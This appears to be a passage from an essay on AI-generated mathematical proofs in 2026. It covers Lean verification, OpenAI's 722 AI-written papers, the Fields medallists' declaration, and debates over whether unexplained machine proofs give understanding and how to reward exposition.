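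Only the first of Buzzard's questions requires mathematical judgement. It was easy to answer for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already vetted Mathlib's short definition. It was harder to answer for the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in October. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

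Mathematicians still have authority over what a theorem means, and they can lose it by rushing. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that hurrying it would probably do lasting damage. For example, if a library contains a subtly wrong definition, people may write thousands of valid proofs about the wrong thing.

### Seven hundred papers at once

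Human referees are worse than Lean at finding errors, but they also ask whether a result is new and interesting, whether the authors have credited earlier work, and whether other people can follow the argument. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI gave mathematicians far more refereeing than they could do.

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released 722 AI-generated papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, and special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model was given. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer put the cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more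 results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof had taken thousands of agents.

Many mathematicians were amazed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had considered one of the results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer called the AI's solutions deeply creative. He recognised his own trick, from a paper on the curvature of shapes, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". But The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026) describes fears for peer review, research culture and the value of a doctorate.

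By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. But few people could have read most of the papers by then. At one full-time week per paper, a single referee would need about 15 years to review all 722.

Lean reduced this work, but less than a casual reader might have thought. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and the three withdrawn papers had none. However, in the same Xena post, Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For instance, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but anyone who saw only that the paper came with Lean code would have believed more than the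 code proves.

Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, had announced a partial remedy in August, a registry for Lean-verified mathematics called Palomar. He explains in *Palomar* (2026) that people who don't know Lean well find it hard to tell whether code proves what its authors claim, and the registry aims to make this clearer. It does not identify which of the 722 papers are worth reading.

Lean has also changed when people announce results. After the Navier–Stokes dispute, a writer on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that mathematicians were using Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before writing an explanation others could follow. There may be less reward for explaining it by then.

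### Understanding first

The 25 Fields medallists had warned about this in September, in a declaration published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They argue that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had new ideas, which other mathematicians studied for years, simplified, and eventually put in textbooks. AI companies want solutions because they show what a model can do, and they can get those solutions without anyone developing or studying new ideas. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground", and that ideas will never fully develop if no mathematician works on them.

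More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding matters most but was dissatisfied with the declaration. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by their publication lists. He writes that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

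In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Tim Gowers (2026), another Fields medallist, describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who solve problems mainly in order to understand to those who seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems. He agrees that mathematics is in crisis, but he thinks it has been good to have both kinds, and he didn’t want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament was wrong.

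Gowers also tells a story that supports part of the declaration. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and noticed a pattern:

| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 0, 1, 8, 27, 64 |
| First differences | 1, 7, 19, 37 |
| Second differences | 6, 12, 18 |
| Third differences | 6, 6 |

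Repeating this with nth powers always ends in a constant, n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He never proved the theorem, but when his teachers later covered difference sequences, he understood them much better because he had found them himself.

But Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, and Gowers still learned from it. A child can likewise learn from a problem that AI has solved. AI does take away the hope of being first, and nobody knows how many people would spend years on a hard problem without that hope.

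The Association for Human Mathematics launched in the week of the Navier–Stokes announcement. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), members object that nobody can reasonably claim to understand the Riemann proof or to be responsible for it. They also write that no mathematician could confirm the proof "with full certainty", though the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later. They accuse AI companies of using the hypothesis as publicity and call for democratic oversight of them.

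Accountability matters less here than in most research. Readers need someone to answer for a clinical trial because they cannot rerun it, but anyone with enough computer memory can recheck the Riemann proof. The association's point about power is harder to answer. Anyone can use the checking programs for free, but only Anthropic's staff could use the model that produced the proof. Mathematicians can verify whatever a company gives them, but they have no say in which problems it works on, and they may not be able to ask its model further questions.

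### Is it a proof?

Some people would deny that mathematicians have a proof at all. Cutts reports that a year before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said he would not count a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof and "just [didn't] care" that it existed.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede defend a similar view in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof should be intelligible, so that mathematicians can grasp its ideas, and shareable, so that they can pass those ideas on. They think proof is special because it gives people reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Mathematicians often do take one another's word in practice, but each of them could in principle check the proof.

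The Riemann proof meets this standard better than most in one respect. Someone who runs a checker on it depends only on the computer and a few programs, while a mathematician who cites a long paper from another field usually depends on its author, referee and editor. But the proof fails on intelligibility. A person who has run the checker has excellent evidence that a proof exists, but could not use that evidence to convince a colleague who distrusted computers.

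Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in September, in one of two responses published by Proofs and Prompts, that standards of proof have always changed. His examples are symbolic calculation, computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, which spans thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Because mathematicians already use theorems they haven't digested, he sees machine-made proofs as additions to their toolkit. He compares the loss of old skills to what happened when satellite navigation made longitude easy to determine.

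The comparison works for people who only want to use the theorem. Many papers prove results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those results no longer depend on an unproved assumption. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to work only if a generalised version of the hypothesis was true. Alpöge's proof covers that version, so the test is now certain to work, and a programmer can use it without knowing anything about the proof.

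But a navigator just wants to know where the ship is, while many mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, partly because the reason may help with the next one. The classification is also an imperfect precedent. No single person could absorb all of it, but people wrote every part, much as Hardwig's 99 physicists shared out the evidence. The Riemann proof has long stretches that no person has ever followed.

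So mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, as securely as they know almost anything, but they don't yet have most of the expertise people would consult them for. A number theorist can now say that the hypothesis holds, but so can anyone who has read the news. If asked which step of the proof matters most, or whether the same method would settle a related problem, the number theorist may have little to add.

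The result may count as expert knowledge fairly soon. Rubinstein posted a 164-page draft of his guide to the proof on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. The guide still reduces the hypothesis to 13 others, which it states in classical terms but does not prove. The Lean proof has no gaps, so these are gaps only in the explanation. A shortened Lean proof followed on 25 November. However, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

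AI will probably do some of the distilling, just as it is already helping Rubinstein. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this year, predicted in July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose insightful definitions as well as proofs. If he is right, AI may teach people to understand the proof. The medallists would then have little reason to complain that understanding was missing, though they might still mind that it came from AI.

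### Rewarding people who explain

Tao (2026) proposed a response in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, before either Millennium problem was solved. He divides problem-solving into five stages and argues that mathematicians have rewarded the first far more than the rest. That did little harm while proofs were scarce, because mathematicians had time to take each good proof through the other stages. When proofs are abundant, they pile up at each stage. The table applies his stages to the Riemann proof.

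| Stage | The Riemann proof in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Find a proof | Done |
| Verify it | Done within about a day |
| Explain it clearly | Begun, with a draft guide |
| Have the community digest and accept it | Accepted as correct, not yet digested |
| Work it into the standard theory | Still to come |

Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and the slow work of turning a result into textbook material. He also suggests that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can show they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with proper attribution. He would call a proof that no human can explain "incomplete", even if a computer has verified it.

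By that rule, the Riemann proof should wait, since Alpöge admits he has not mastered all of it. Waiting would do little harm if mathematicians could use the theorem in the meantime, and a registry such as Palomar could record that it is true. Journals would then publish explanations and no longer certify that theorems are correct.

A talk is a sensible test because it is hard to fake. Counting expository papers would work less well because AI can write those too. Tao warns that AI prose can be too smooth even when it is correct. As a young man, he struggled through the analyst Jean Bourgain's difficult papers, covering one with frustrated notes, and came to understand how Bourgain thought. Readers learn which parts are hard by seeing where an author struggled. An AI-polished proof may make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

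The proposal will change little unless hiring committees act on it. Suppose a committee gives 10 points for a new theorem and 10 for explaining a difficult proof. If a young mathematician can get a theorem from an AI system in an afternoon but needs six months to understand someone else's proof, she would be foolish to choose the explanation. Even 50 points for it would not be enough. The committee would have to almost stop counting theorems found by AI, which would be hard on people who found theirs unaided but cannot show that they did.

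### Where no computer can check

The medallists believe that other scientific and creative professions face similar problems. *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the Association for Human Mathematics also sees mathematics as a test case. The worry about training readily applies to other fields, for example to law students and junior doctors.

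The reassuring part of the Riemann story mostly does not apply to other fields. Mathematicians could do without understanding for a while because they had another way to know the result was right. In most fields, understanding is one of the main ways experts catch mistakes. If an AI system recommends the right treatment for 950 out of 1,000 patients, doctors who understand the disease might notice that 30 of the 50 bad recommendations make no sense. If the doctors stop understanding the disease and simply follow the system, all 50 patients get the wrong treatment.

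Experiments can sometimes replace a proof checker. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain, and the doctors were right to, because they could see that it worked. Cutts expects mathematics after AI to look more like natural science, in which researchers routinely rely on instruments and have to interpret the results. But a trial takes years, and it shows what happens to patients on average. Experiments also can't settle questions that nobody can test repeatedly, such as why a war began or what a contract requires.

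Buzzard's first question is also harder to answer in other fields. A computer can rerun the code behind a study of unemployment and confirm every number in it, but it cannot confirm that the survey reached the right people, or that "unemployed" in the data means what the minister reading the study thinks it means. Mathematicians could settle the equivalent question for the Riemann hypothesis by agreeing on two lines of code, whereas an economist has to defend each choice of sample and definition, which she can do only if she understands the study.
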